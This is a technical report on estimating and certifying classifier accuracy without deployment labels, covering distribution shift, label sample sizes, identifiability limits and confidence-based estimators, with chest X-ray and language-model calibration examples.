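# Assuring Deep Learning Models Without Labels: What Unsupervised Methods Can and Cannot Establish

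## What it takes to show that a model is reliable

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as labeling a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". In deep learning, engineers give a neural network many thousands of inputs with the right answers, adjust its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match, and then test it on examples they held back. A claim that a model is 90% accurate nearly always comes from such a test. The test measures accuracy under the conditions in which the examples were collected. Accuracy may differ a year later or in another building, and this is much harder to check once nobody records the right answers.

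Engineers call the effort to establish whether a model is reliable "assurance." Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, define assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, without unacceptable risk, while it operates within a defined scope. An accuracy figure can therefore provide such grounds only if its scope is stated. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, ask for auditable evidence about inputs absent from the training data, with the assumptions and limitations stated.

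### A classifier moves to a second hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and then ran it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. Their experiment illustrates nearly every term in the field.

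A label is the correct answer for an input, obtained independently of the model being judged. Here, it records whether a film shows pneumonia. The labelled Mount Sinai films are source data, which come from the conditions under which engineers trained and validated the model. The NIH films are deployment data, the inputs a model receives in use, which normally come without labels. For their research, Zech and colleagues had labels for both sets of films, so they could measure the drop in performance. They used AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.802 on new Mount Sinai films and 0.717 on the NIH films.

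Most label-free methods try to estimate a simpler quantity, accuracy, the share of inputs for which the model's answer matches the label. Accuracy is easy to misread. Only 1.2% of the NIH films showed pneumonia, so a program that always answers "no pneumonia" would be 98.8% accurate on them but have no clinical value.

Even without labels, an observer can see the network's confidence, which is the probability it attaches to its own answer, and the list of numbers it reduces each image to before answering. In the pneumonia networks, one late layer had 15 of these numbers, so each film becomes a point in a 15-dimensional feature space, where films that the network processes alike lie close together. A label-free signal is any quantity computed from deployment data without using their labels, even if it was tuned on labelled source data.

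If a model's confidence were calibrated, it would be enough to show whether the model is reliable. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But a model that is calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another. Zech and colleagues plotted predicted probabilities against observed frequencies, where a slope of 1 means that the two rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 for a network trained on data from Mount Sinai and tested on data from NIH, and 10.4 for a network trained on NIH data and tested on Mount Sinai data.

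*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts changes like those between the two hospitals by how they affect the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the relation P(Y | X) between input and correct answer stays the same. The NIH patients were younger than those at Mount Sinai, with a mean age of 46.9 versus 63.2. If that were the only difference, the correct diagnosis for a given film would be the same in both places.

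Under label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. Suppose the network is calibrated at Mount Sinai and gives a film an 80% probability of pneumonia. If only the class frequencies differ between the two sites, Bayes' rule divides the odds by about 43 for the same film at NIH, so the probability there should be roughly 9%.

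Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same film now has a different correct answer. New diagnostic guidelines would cause it. A less obvious cause, present in this dataset, is a difference in how the labels were produced. The NIH labels came from rule-based software that parsed the radiology reports, and the Mount Sinai labels came from a different program, which the researchers had fitted to a few hundred hand-labelled reports. Identical films could therefore have different labels.

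A real move probably mixes all of these kinds of shift, and a method that is sound under one may be useless under another. Covariate shift, for example, assumes that P(Y | X) is unchanged. Testing that assumption requires labels, and Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, note that it is typically unverifiable in practice without an explicit test.

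### Why the labels are missing

Labelling takes experts' time. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), which concerns a commercial imaging tool, says that checking past predictions by hand takes a prohibitive amount of time and expertise. Some labels also arrive late. When a scan looks clean, a missed tumour may be discovered only if the patient returns months later.

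A model can prevent some labels from ever arriving. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that an AI system's recommendation may alter the outcome meant to check it. For example, if the network flags pneumonia, the doctor prescribes antibiotics and the patient recovers, the recovery doesn't show whether the flag was right.

A popular workaround is to have a language model extract a diagnosis from the radiologist's written report and use it as a surrogate label. This is much cheaper, but the surrogate label can be wrong, so an apparent classifier error may be an error in the label. The report is also not independent evidence if the radiologist saw the classifier's output before writing it.

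Software testers call this the oracle problem. In *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023) describe two ways to estimate accuracy in operation: labelling a small sample of operational inputs by hand, or using an automatic procedure to judge the outputs. They also warn against estimating accuracy from the number of failures found by tests designed to expose them, because the test inputs need not resemble the inputs in use.

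The automatic route is often called "unsupervised", which is a bit misleading, because in this literature the word nearly always means that the deployment data has no labels and the source data has plenty. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, start from a trained model, its labelled training set and a batch of unlabelled test inputs. Guerriero and colleagues also rely on training data, which they mine for properties that correct answers should have, and they flag outputs that violate those properties. An assumption has to connect the source data to the deployment data, because deployment inputs and model outputs alone do not determine how many of the outputs are correct. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, call statistical inference from unlabelled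 data and predictions alone invalid.

### Estimates, alarms and certificates

Suppose a tool has monitored the pneumonia network at the second hospital for a month without labels. Its results could support claims of different strengths.

The weakest form of claim is an estimate of the model's accuracy on deployment data with no guaranteed error bound, such as "about 88% of last month's answers were right". Chen and colleagues state the aim as a small absolute difference between the estimate and the true accuracy on the batch. A good record on earlier shifts is evidence for the estimate, but it does not limit how far off the estimate can be on an untested shift.

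An alarm is a rule that signals suspected deterioration in a model's performance. A good one has low rates of false alarms and missed failures. Dolin and colleagues frame the alarm as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that performance has dropped by no more than some tolerance τ. The alarm goes off when the data make this hypothesis implausible. They call a method "statistically valid" only if it has explicit guarantees on such error rates.

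Testing that hypothesis directly requires labels, so label-free alarms test something related. One version that Guan and colleagues describe checks whether the distribution of the model's outputs has shifted by more than a threshold. If a perfect pneumonia classifier were moved from Mount Sinai to NIH, its share of positive outputs would fall from 34% to about 1%. The alarm would go off even though the classifier made no errors at either site. The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is reliable either, because, as Dolin and colleagues note, statistical tests on high-dimensional inputs can have little power to detect a real change.

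In this report, a certificate is a bound on the model's error rate that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions that can be checked, though regulators use the word in other senses. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their accuracy estimate under conditions that include the helper networks they train rarely erring on inputs that the original model gets right. They consider the conditions mild, and their experiments on 59 tasks lend support to that view. But checking whether this condition holds on a new batch of deployment data requires the missing labels, so in use the theorem gives a well-supported estimate rather than a certificate.

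### What a few hundred labels buy

The alternative is to label some deployment data. Suppose an expert labels 300 films drawn at random from those the second hospital is taking now, and the network matches the expert on every one. If the network's true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make it smaller. So the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

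If a model makes no errors on n cases, the bound on its error rate is roughly 3/n, a rule of three that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A single error among the 300 films raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Drug-safety analysts use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 films came from children, and the model made no errors on them, the bound for children is 10%.

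Most classifiers make errors, so their accuracy has to be estimated. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed accuracy on n random cases misses the true accuracy by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% with t = 0.02 gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600 labels to estimate accuracy to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. A margin of 5 points requires about 740 labels, and a margin of 1 point about 18,400. These are worst-case numbers. If accuracy is near 95%, the normal approximation requires only about 460 labels for the 2-point margin, but this relies on guessing the accuracy before measuring it.

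Both calculations assume that the cases are fresh random draws from the conditions of use, that the model stays fixed, that nobody used those cases to build or select it, and that the labels are right. They don't depend on the size of the network, how it works, or how many films the hospital takes. The cases also need to be independent, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. The 112,120 NIH films came from 30,805 patients, so 300 films may represent far fewer than 300 people, and a model that errs on one of a patient's films may well err on the rest.

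The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, however many labels it was based on. Vadlamani and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from three hospitals, using a dataset from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. The classifier's accuracy was 96.6% on 33,560 held-back images from those hospitals. Hoeffding's margin for a sample of that size is about 0.7 points, if one generously treats images cut from the same slides as independent, but it does not account for differences between hospitals. At two other hospitals the accuracy was 78.7% and 67.3%; the classes are balanced, so random guessing would get 50%. *WILDS* lists patient populations, slide staining and image acquisition among the things that vary between hospitals, and singles out staining as the most likely problem.

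Testing on a broader pool of hospitals does not necessarily show how a model will perform at a new one. When Zech and colleagues trained and tested a model on pooled films from Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUC rose to 0.931, but it was only 0.815 on films from Indiana. Ranking the pooled films only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861, and a separate network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, so recognising the hospital probably raised the model's score on the pooled test. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that predictive performance similarly fell by half on new hospital systems.

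Time has the same effect as distance. Dolin and colleagues assume that data are drawn independently from one distribution within each monitoring period, but not across periods, and Kapusta and colleagues make any declaration of assurance conditional on continued revalidation. The labelling therefore has to be repeated. At the 2-point margin, a hospital that checks every quarter needs about 18,400 expert labels a year, which largely explains the interest in methods that don't need them.

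### Right on average and right this time

All of these figures describe average performance, but a radiologist reading a single film needs to know whether the model's answer for that film is right. Chen and colleagues treat accuracy estimation for a batch and error detection for its individual members as separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

Suppose a network reads 1,000 films and gets 50 wrong. If a method flags 50 films as errors, but the network's answers on all 50 are correct, the method's accuracy estimate of 95% is exactly right even though it has found none of the errors. Confidence scores can also be accurate on average without helping to find errors. If the network attached 95% confidence to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated on these films, but the scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, the scores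 might all lie between 98% and 99%, with the 50 wrong answers at the very bottom. That ranking would be ideal for deciding which films to re-read first, but it would not give an accuracy figure, because without labels nobody can tell where in the ranking the wrong answers end.

Guan and colleagues describe a real example close to the second case. In a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury, the models continued to rank patients by risk well, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed rates.

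Dolin and colleagues warn that average metrics can mask deterioration in some groups of patients. A model that is 95% accurate overall could be 97% accurate on nine-tenths of the films and 77% accurate on the remaining tenth. A random sample of 4,600 labels would include about 460 from that tenth, enough to estimate the model's accuracy on them to within about 6 points if someone evaluates them separately.

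## Why unlabelled data alone do not fix a model's accuracy

Unlabelled inputs cost almost nothing, unlike labels, but they cannot establish a classifier's accuracy on their own, however many are collected.

In two hypothetical cases, the second hospital takes the same 1,000 films, and the pneumonia network gives the same answers with the same confidences. Every answer is right in case A, but in case B the true diagnosis of every film is the opposite, so every answer is wrong. A label-free method has only the films, the network's outputs and internal numbers, and the labelled source data. These are identical in both cases, so the method gives the same accuracy estimate. If it estimates 90%, it is 10 points off in A and 90 points off in B. An estimate of 50% has the smallest worst-case error, but it is still 50 points off in each case.

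Adding more films doesn't help, because each new film also has the same image and the same model output in both worlds. In general, if two worlds produce the same unlabelled data but the model's accuracy differs between them by d, every label-free estimate of that accuracy is off by at least d/2 in at least one of them.

World B is absurd, but we can rule it out only because we already know something about how films relate to diagnoses. The films alone are consistent with it. A label-free estimate therefore needs some such knowledge as an assumption. A quantity is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it, so the practical question is which assumptions make accuracy identifiable.

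### One test result, several accuracies

Both worlds can be plausible. Suppose a medical test can return a result b. In the source data, half the cases are positive, and b occurs in 90% of positives and 30% of negatives. The model predicts "positive" when b occurs and "negative" otherwise, so it is right on 90% of positives and 70% of negatives, and its source accuracy is 80%. Overall, b occurs in 60% of source cases and 84% of deployment cases.

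Under label shift, only the share of positives, π, has changed, so the model still predicts positive for 90% of positives and 30% of negatives. It predicts positive for 84% of the unlabelled data, so 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.84, which gives π = 0.9. The model's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 88%.

Under covariate shift, the probability that a case is positive given its test result stays the same. In the source data, 75% of the cases with b were positive (0.45/0.60) and 87.5% of the cases without b were negative (0.35/0.40). The model's accuracy is now 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875, or 77%.

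Under unrestricted concept shift, the correct answers can be anything, so the accuracy can lie anywhere from 0 to 100%. Here is how 1,000 deployment cases would divide under each assumption:

| | b, positive | b, negative | no b, positive | no b, negative | Model is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 810 | 30 | 90 | 70 | 880 |
| Covariate shift | 630 | 210 | 20 | 140 | 770 |
| Concept shift, best case | 840 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 1,000 |
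| Concept shift, worst case | 0 | 840 | 160 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has 840 cases with b and 160 without, and an observer without labels can see only those two totals. The model's accuracy may have risen by 8 points or fallen by 3. A million more unlabelled cases would confirm the 84% but would not rule out any of the four rows. Labels would distinguish the rows quickly. If an expert labelled 50 cases with b, about 48 would be positive under label shift and about 38 under covariate shift.

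Unlabelled data can still refute some assumptions. Under label shift, the rate of b must lie between 30% (all negatives) and 90% (all positives), so a rate of 95% would show that something other than the label proportions had changed. No rate of b would rule out covariate shift.

### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this result. They assume an observer who knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels at the source and the exact distribution of inputs in deployment. No real observer knows this much, and the assumption means that the result does not depend on sample size. They show (Proposition 1) that, without further assumptions, accuracy in deployment is identifiable if and only if these distributions determine a unique P(Y | X) for the deployment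 data.

Anyone who knows P(X) and P(Y | X) can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. Conversely, if an observer can't rule out either of two candidates for P(Y | X), P and P′, we can build a classifier whose accuracy the observer can't determine. It predicts "negative" wherever P makes the positive class more likely than P′ does, and "positive" wherever P makes it less likely. On all of those inputs it is wrong more often under P than under P′, so its accuracy depends on which candidate is true.

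It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). In the example, a method that is correct under label shift must give an estimate of 88%, which is 11 points too high under covariate shift.

A similar limit applies to domain adaptation, which builds a predictor for a new population from labelled source data and unlabelled data from the new population. Garg and colleagues cite Ben-David and co-authors (2010), among others, for the result that nobody can find the optimal predictor this way without further assumptions. Proposition 1 shows that judging an existing model is in general just as hard, even though the answer is a single number, because judging an arbitrary classifier requires knowing P(Y | X), which is also enough to build the best one.

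The result concerns an arbitrary classifier, and the one in the proof is chosen after looking at the two candidates. A hospital has one particular classifier, whose accuracy may be identifiable even when P(Y | X) is not. Suppose b occurred in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, with equal source classes as before. The model would then be right on 90% of each class, so under label shift its accuracy would be 90% whatever the class mix. Under covariate shift it would also be 90%, because at the source the model is right 90% of the time on either test result. If b occurred in 82% of deployment cases, the two assumptions would give different probabilities that a case with b is positive (99% under label shift, 90% under covariate shift) but the same accuracy for the model.

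This symmetric case also reveals a small error in the paper. To illustrate the corollary, Garg and colleagues replace the two-valued test with inputs drawn from two bell curves, one for each class. They claim that the error under covariate shift differs from the error under label shift for every classifier, but the second term of the difference in their appendix has the wrong sign. With the correct sign, the two terms cancel and the errors are equal when the classes are equally common in the source data and the cut-off lies halfway between the curves. The proof of Proposition 1 doesn't use this example, so the general result stands.

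### Language models and their judges

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) applies the two-worlds argument to language models. It is a single-author preprint from April 2026, and parts of it need correction.

Wang studies how well a method can estimate expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If answers given with confidence p are right with frequency η(p), the calibration gap is Δ(p) = η(p) − p, and ECE is the average of |Δ(p)| over the model's answers. A constant L limits how sharply the gap can vary, so if two confidences differ by 0.1, their gaps differ by at most 0.1 × L. Wang proves that for every method that uses no labels, some gap function within this limit makes the method's expected error at least min(L, 1)/2. When L is 1 or more, the expected error is therefore at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, however many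 questions the method uses.

Wang extends the theorem to language-model judges, which grade another model's answers, and claims that it holds however capable the judge is. Another corollary covers self-consistency checks, which test whether a model gives the same answer when asked a question several times. Access to the model's weights and training data doesn't help in general either, because calibration is "a property of the model-world interface, not of the model alone".

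The proof compares a world where the gap is 0 at every confidence with one where it is min(L, 1) at every confidence. When L is at least 1, accuracy in the second world equals confidence plus 1, so answers given with 90% confidence would have to be right 190% of the time. That is impossible, so the proof fails as written.

It can be repaired with a different second world, in which every answer is wrong. Then η(p) = 0 and the gap is −p, which changes exactly as fast as the confidence does, so L = 1 permits it. The ECE in this world equals the model's mean confidence. In the first world, where the model is perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 0. The two worlds look identical without labels, so every label-free method is off by at least half the mean confidence in one of them. (If L is below 1, a gap of −Lp gives the same bound multiplied by L.)

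How much this weakens the theorem depends on the model. Wang tested three language models on the 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and found mean confidences of 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. The repaired bound is therefore between 0.48 and 0.495, very close to the original 0.5. For a model with a mean confidence of 0.6, it would be only 0.3.

One of the corollaries is false as stated. Wang claims that for any δ up to min(L, 1), every label-free method's ECE estimate is off by at least δ/2 for some model whose ECE is exactly δ. But a method that always outputs δ is exactly right for all such models. The two-worlds argument supports a weaker claim, that every label-free method must be off by at least δ/2 either for such a model or for a perfectly calibrated one.

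The theorem shows that a judge's grades can't establish the judge's own reliability, but it doesn't show that judges are useless. A judge that has learned chemistry can usually recognise a wrong answer in chemistry. The theorem's worst case includes worlds where the correct answers contradict everything the judge has learned, and nobody worries much about those in practice. Evidence that a judge is reliable has to come from questions with known answers, together with an assumption that the judge's record on them carries over to new questions.

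### "Zero information" and a correlation of 0.95

Wang's results show that a model's confidence is informative about which answers are right. Confidence and accuracy on MMLU have rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.95 across the three models, all statistically significant. Yet Wang heads the section containing these results with the claim that self-evaluation provides "zero information".

The two findings are compatible because the theorem concerns what someone can conclude without labels, and Wang needed labels to compute the correlations. Anyone who expects confident answers to be right more often on a new set of questions is assuming that the correlations carry over.

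The data are another case of a useful ranking with a badly wrong level:

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 96% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 98% | 83.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99% | 72.7% |

Using mean confidence to estimate accuracy would give figures that are too high by about 12, 14 and 26 points for the three models. These errors are far smaller than the worst case but far too large for most purposes. The estimates would also rank the models in reverse order of accuracy, even though each model's more confident answers tend to be correct more often.

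Wang's second piece of evidence, that confidence does not predict the size of the calibration gap, is weak. The abstract reports that 80% of the correlations are non-significant, but a later section gives 89% of 14 benchmark–model pairs, which is impossible because 12 of 14 is 86% and 13 of 14 is 93%. The appendix lists ten correlations, eight of them non-significant, which matches the 80%. Three of those eight are −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, exactly what a rank correlation over three data points would give. Three points can almost never produce a significant result, so the lack of one is weak evidence against a relationship.

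The same table contains a real example of the case where every answer is wrong. Llama-4-Maverick has an error rate of 100% on 701 questions from WinoGrande, a benchmark with two options per question. Blind guessing would get about half the questions right, so ignorance can't explain the score. The most likely cause is a mismatch between the format of the model's answers and the answer key. The model's mean confidence on these questions was about 96%, and the confidences would not have revealed the problem.

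### When the model may have trained on the labels

In the hospital example, deployment conditions differ from source conditions. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) shows that unlabelled data can fail to determine a model's accuracy even when the two match.

Talwar is concerned about contamination, because developers train large models on much of the internet, which may include the benchmarks later used to test them. In his setting, a learner and an evaluator share one sample of labelled examples. The learner may use the sample in any way, including memorising it, to produce a model. The evaluator must then estimate how the model performs on the whole distribution from which the sample came.

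If the evaluator sees the model's outputs only on the shared sample, it can evaluate the model only when a small number of distinct inputs makes up most of the distribution. Otherwise, two models could give the same outputs on the whole sample while one is accurate and the other inaccurate everywhere else. This is the two-worlds argument with the labels fixed and the model varying. Some real distributions meet the condition. Talwar cites a count of Reddit posts in which 10,000 distinct words account for nearly 93% of all word occurrences, so a text-to-speech system could be evaluated word by word. Chest X-rays would not meet it, because practically no film recurs.

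Talwar then gives the evaluator unlimited fresh unlabelled inputs and lets it query the model on them. He also assumes that the correct labels follow one of a known set of rules. Even so, if there is a fixed chance that the labelled sample leaves more than one rule possible, the evaluator's error cannot shrink to zero, however many unlabelled inputs it uses.

His example is the set of parity rules. Each input is a string of, say, 100 zeros and ones. A rule picks out certain positions, and the label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, and each label rules out at most half of those that remain, so at least two are left after 99 labels. Suppose exactly two are left and the learner picks one at random as its model. Any two parity rules disagree on exactly half of all strings, so the model is either perfect or 50% accurate, and both cases fit the labels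 equally well. The evaluator could query the model on every possible string and still not know which is true. Its safest estimate is 75%, which is off by 25 points either way.

The usual measure of how many labels such a set of rules requires is its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a rule for each possible pattern of labels. Rules of the form "positive above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single input either label but cannot make the lower of two inputs positive and the higher one negative. Parity rules on 100 positions have a VC dimension of 100. Talwar summarises his lower bound as requiring at least as many labelled points as the VC dimension.

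That summary is looser than the theorem, which formally requires that the labels determine the rule. Talwar says the VC dimension follows from this condition only "generically", meaning unless the distribution and the rules fit together in a special way. If nearly all inputs were copies of one string, for example, a single label for that string would determine the labels of nearly all inputs. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the remaining error. With cut-off rules, no finite sample fixes the cut-off exactly, but after 100 random labels the rules that remain disagree on only about 2% of inputs, so the evaluator can estimate accuracy to within roughly that margin. With parity rules, the remaining disagreement is as large as it can be.

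Talwar shows that a model can agree with the labelled sample and behave like one of the possible rules on fresh inputs, yet still be inaccurate. It can memorise the right answers on the sample and follow one of the other possible rules everywhere else. He gets further with self-correctors, which query the model at related inputs to reconstruct a consistent rule, but they still need a labelled sample whose size grows with the VC dimension.

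All of this follows from estimating accuracy with labels already used in training. With fresh labels, the number needed does not depend on the VC dimension. The 740 randomly sampled labels that give a 5-point margin for the pneumonia network would give the same margin for a parity rule on a million positions.

### Are the worst cases rare?

These theorems allow for shifts that don't occur in practice, such as diagnoses reversing between hospitals. A method that works on nearly all the shifts that do occur would be valuable even if someone could construct a shift that defeats it. Garg and colleagues take this view. After proving that no method works in general, they propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence and report that its estimates of accuracy were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods across many real and synthetic shifts. They add that it must fail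 on some types of shift.

I think the reply is right but incomplete. A worst-case bound can't show that a method is usually wrong. By the worst-case standard, a method that always answers "50%" is as good as any other, which suggests that the standard is a poor way to choose between methods. But "rare" is a claim about how often each kind of shift occurs, and the evidence for it comes from past shifts with labelled data.

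Suppose experience suggests that when b rises to 84%, label shift is four times as likely as covariate shift. The best estimate of the model's accuracy is then 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 77%, or about 86%. Unlike in most statistical problems, more data would not gradually outweigh this initial judgement. Further unlabelled cases with the same 84% rate fit both explanations equally well, so the odds stay at four to one. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the experience behind those odds, and a hospital with a new scanner may have no relevant experience.

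The alternative is to adopt an assumption strong enough to exclude the other worlds. The main ones are these:

- Covariate shift, provided that every kind of input found in deployment also occurs in the source data. Garg and colleagues recover accuracy by reweighting the source cases by how much more common each input has become. In the example, cases with b get a weight of 0.84/0.60 = 1.4 and the others 0.16/0.40 = 0.4, which gives 77%.
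- Label shift, provided that no class looks like a mixture of the others. The weights now depend on the class, 1.8 for positives and 0.2 for negatives, which gives 88%. A third class in which b occurred 60% of the time would break the method, since it would be indistinguishable from an even mixture of positives and negatives.
- A weaker form of either assumption, applied to a summary of the input instead of the input itself. The summary must contain everything about the input that bears on the label. Hospitals could then differ in the brightness of their films, say, as long as brightness tells a doctor nothing about pneumonia.
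- Calibration on the deployment data. This is an assumption about the classifier, and if it holds, accuracy simply equals mean confidence. On unfamiliar data, as Garg and colleagues warn, it seldom does.
- Several imperfect annotators whose mistakes are independent of one another once the true label is given. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that a model's calibration error is then identifiable without any certainly correct labels, if each annotator's error rates also don't vary with the model's score. Two annotators produce three independent response frequencies, too few to fix five unknowns (two error rates each and the share of positives). Three annotators produce seven frequencies for seven unknowns. Two are enough if the model's scores divide the cases into two groups with different shares of positives. Even then, reversing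 every true label and adjusting the error rates to match would produce the same responses, so one also has to assume, for instance, that a particular annotator says "positive" more often for true positives than for true negatives.
- A limit on concept shift, which gives a range instead of a single value. If the correct answer has changed for at most 5% of cases, and the shift is otherwise covariate shift, the accuracy in the example lies between 72% and 82%. The 5% itself has to come from outside the unlabelled data, for example from knowing that the diagnostic guidelines have barely changed.

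## Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Several methods start from the fact that a calibrated model's mean confidence equals its accuracy. They differ in how they correct for overconfidence.

A network's confidence comes from its last layer, which computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_k into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k))

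The network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Logits of 3 for "pneumonia" and 1 for "no pneumonia" give probabilities of 88% and 12%, so the network predicts "pneumonia" with 88% confidence.

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) explain in *MANO* why this number should be related to accuracy. A logit's size is proportional to the input's distance from a class boundary in feature space, and misclassified inputs tend to lie near boundaries. This reasoning holds if the boundaries run through sparsely populated regions. That condition comes from settings where labelled and unlabelled data share one distribution, so it is an extra assumption under a shift.

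Engineers have long used confidence to reject individual inputs. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) describes a "supervisor" that hands an input to a human when the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Confidence is good enough for rejecting inputs if it ranks them well by how likely the model is to be correct. To estimate accuracy, it must also be neither too high nor too low overall, or there must be some way to correct it.

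### Four estimates from the same confidences

Suppose the pneumonia network has the following confidences, in percent, on ten labelled source films and ten unlabelled deployment films:

| Films | Confidences | Mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 99, 98, 97, 95, 93, 91, 87, 80, 65, 55 | 86 | 80 |
| Deployment | 98, 95, 91, 84, 77, 68, 63, 59, 54, 51 | 74 | unknown |

**Average confidence** takes the mean over the n deployment inputs as the accuracy:

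AC = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ pⱼ(xᵢ)

Here the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 74%. This estimate is correct if overconfidence on some films cancels underconfidence on others. The two don't cancel even on the source films, where the formula gives 86% and the true accuracy is 80%.

**Difference of confidences** (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

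DoC = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean deployment confidence)

This gives 80 − (86 − 74), or 68%. The network no longer has to be calibrated anywhere, but it must be as overconfident in deployment as it is at the source, in this case by 6 points.

**Average Thresholded Confidence** (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, replaces the mean with a count. It uses the labelled source data to find a threshold t for which

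share of source inputs with confidence below t = source error rate

and then takes the share of deployment inputs below t as the deployment error rate. The network got two of the ten source films wrong, so two confidences must fall below t. A threshold of 70% does this. Five deployment confidences are below 70%, so the estimated error is 50%. (With so few films the choice of t is loose. Anything between 65% and 80% fits the source data, and the estimated error ranges from 40% to 60%. A validation set of several thousand films would narrow the gap to almost nothing.)

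ATC does not require every film below the threshold to be wrong. Some algebra shows what it does require:

estimated error − true error = share of inputs that are right but below t − share that are wrong but above t

The two shares are equal on the source data by construction. ATC is accurate in deployment if they stay equal there.

If the network is right on the five deployment films above the threshold and wrong on the five below it, its accuracy is 50% and the ATC estimate is correct. Reversing the true diagnoses of the five films below the threshold would raise the accuracy to 100%, and reversing those of the five above it instead would lower it to 0%. In all three cases, the ATC estimate is 50%, average confidence is 74% and the DoC estimate is 68%.

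**Confidence-based performance estimation** (CBPE) is the version found in monitoring software. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, use the implementation in the NannyML library, and they say it can approximate performance reliably if the model's probabilities are well calibrated and the sample is large enough. The reasoning is that a calibrated probability is also an expected count. If pᵢ is the calibrated probability that film i shows pneumonia, then

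- expected true positives = sum of pᵢ over films the network calls positive
- expected false positives = sum of (1 − pᵢ) over the same films
- expected false negatives = sum of pᵢ over films it calls negative
- expected true negatives = sum of (1 − pᵢ) over those films

Suppose the network answers "pneumonia" on four of the deployment films, with confidences of 95%, 84%, 68% and 63%, and "no pneumonia" on the other six. The expected counts are 3.1 true positives, 0.9 false positives, 1.7 false negatives and 4.3 true negatives. The estimated accuracy is 7.4 out of 10, the same as the average confidence. The counts also give an estimated sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases that the network finds, of 3.1/4.8, or 65%. Sensitivity is more useful than accuracy when pneumonia is rare, but estimating it requires better calibration, because confidence errors that cancel in the overall mean may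 not cancel among the few positive cases.

### How far off the estimates were

Garg and colleagues tested most of these ideas in 2022 on image and text classifiers whose deployment labels they had. They first calibrated each model on source data by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number before the softmax. Dividing the logits 3 and 1 by 2 lowers the confidence from 88% to 73% without changing the answer. They also tested a close relative of CBPE, which measures accuracy at each level of confidence on source data and reweights the levels to match deployment. The table gives the mean absolute error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points:

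| Deployment data | Average confidence, uncalibrated | Average confidence, calibrated | Reweighted by confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet photos, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
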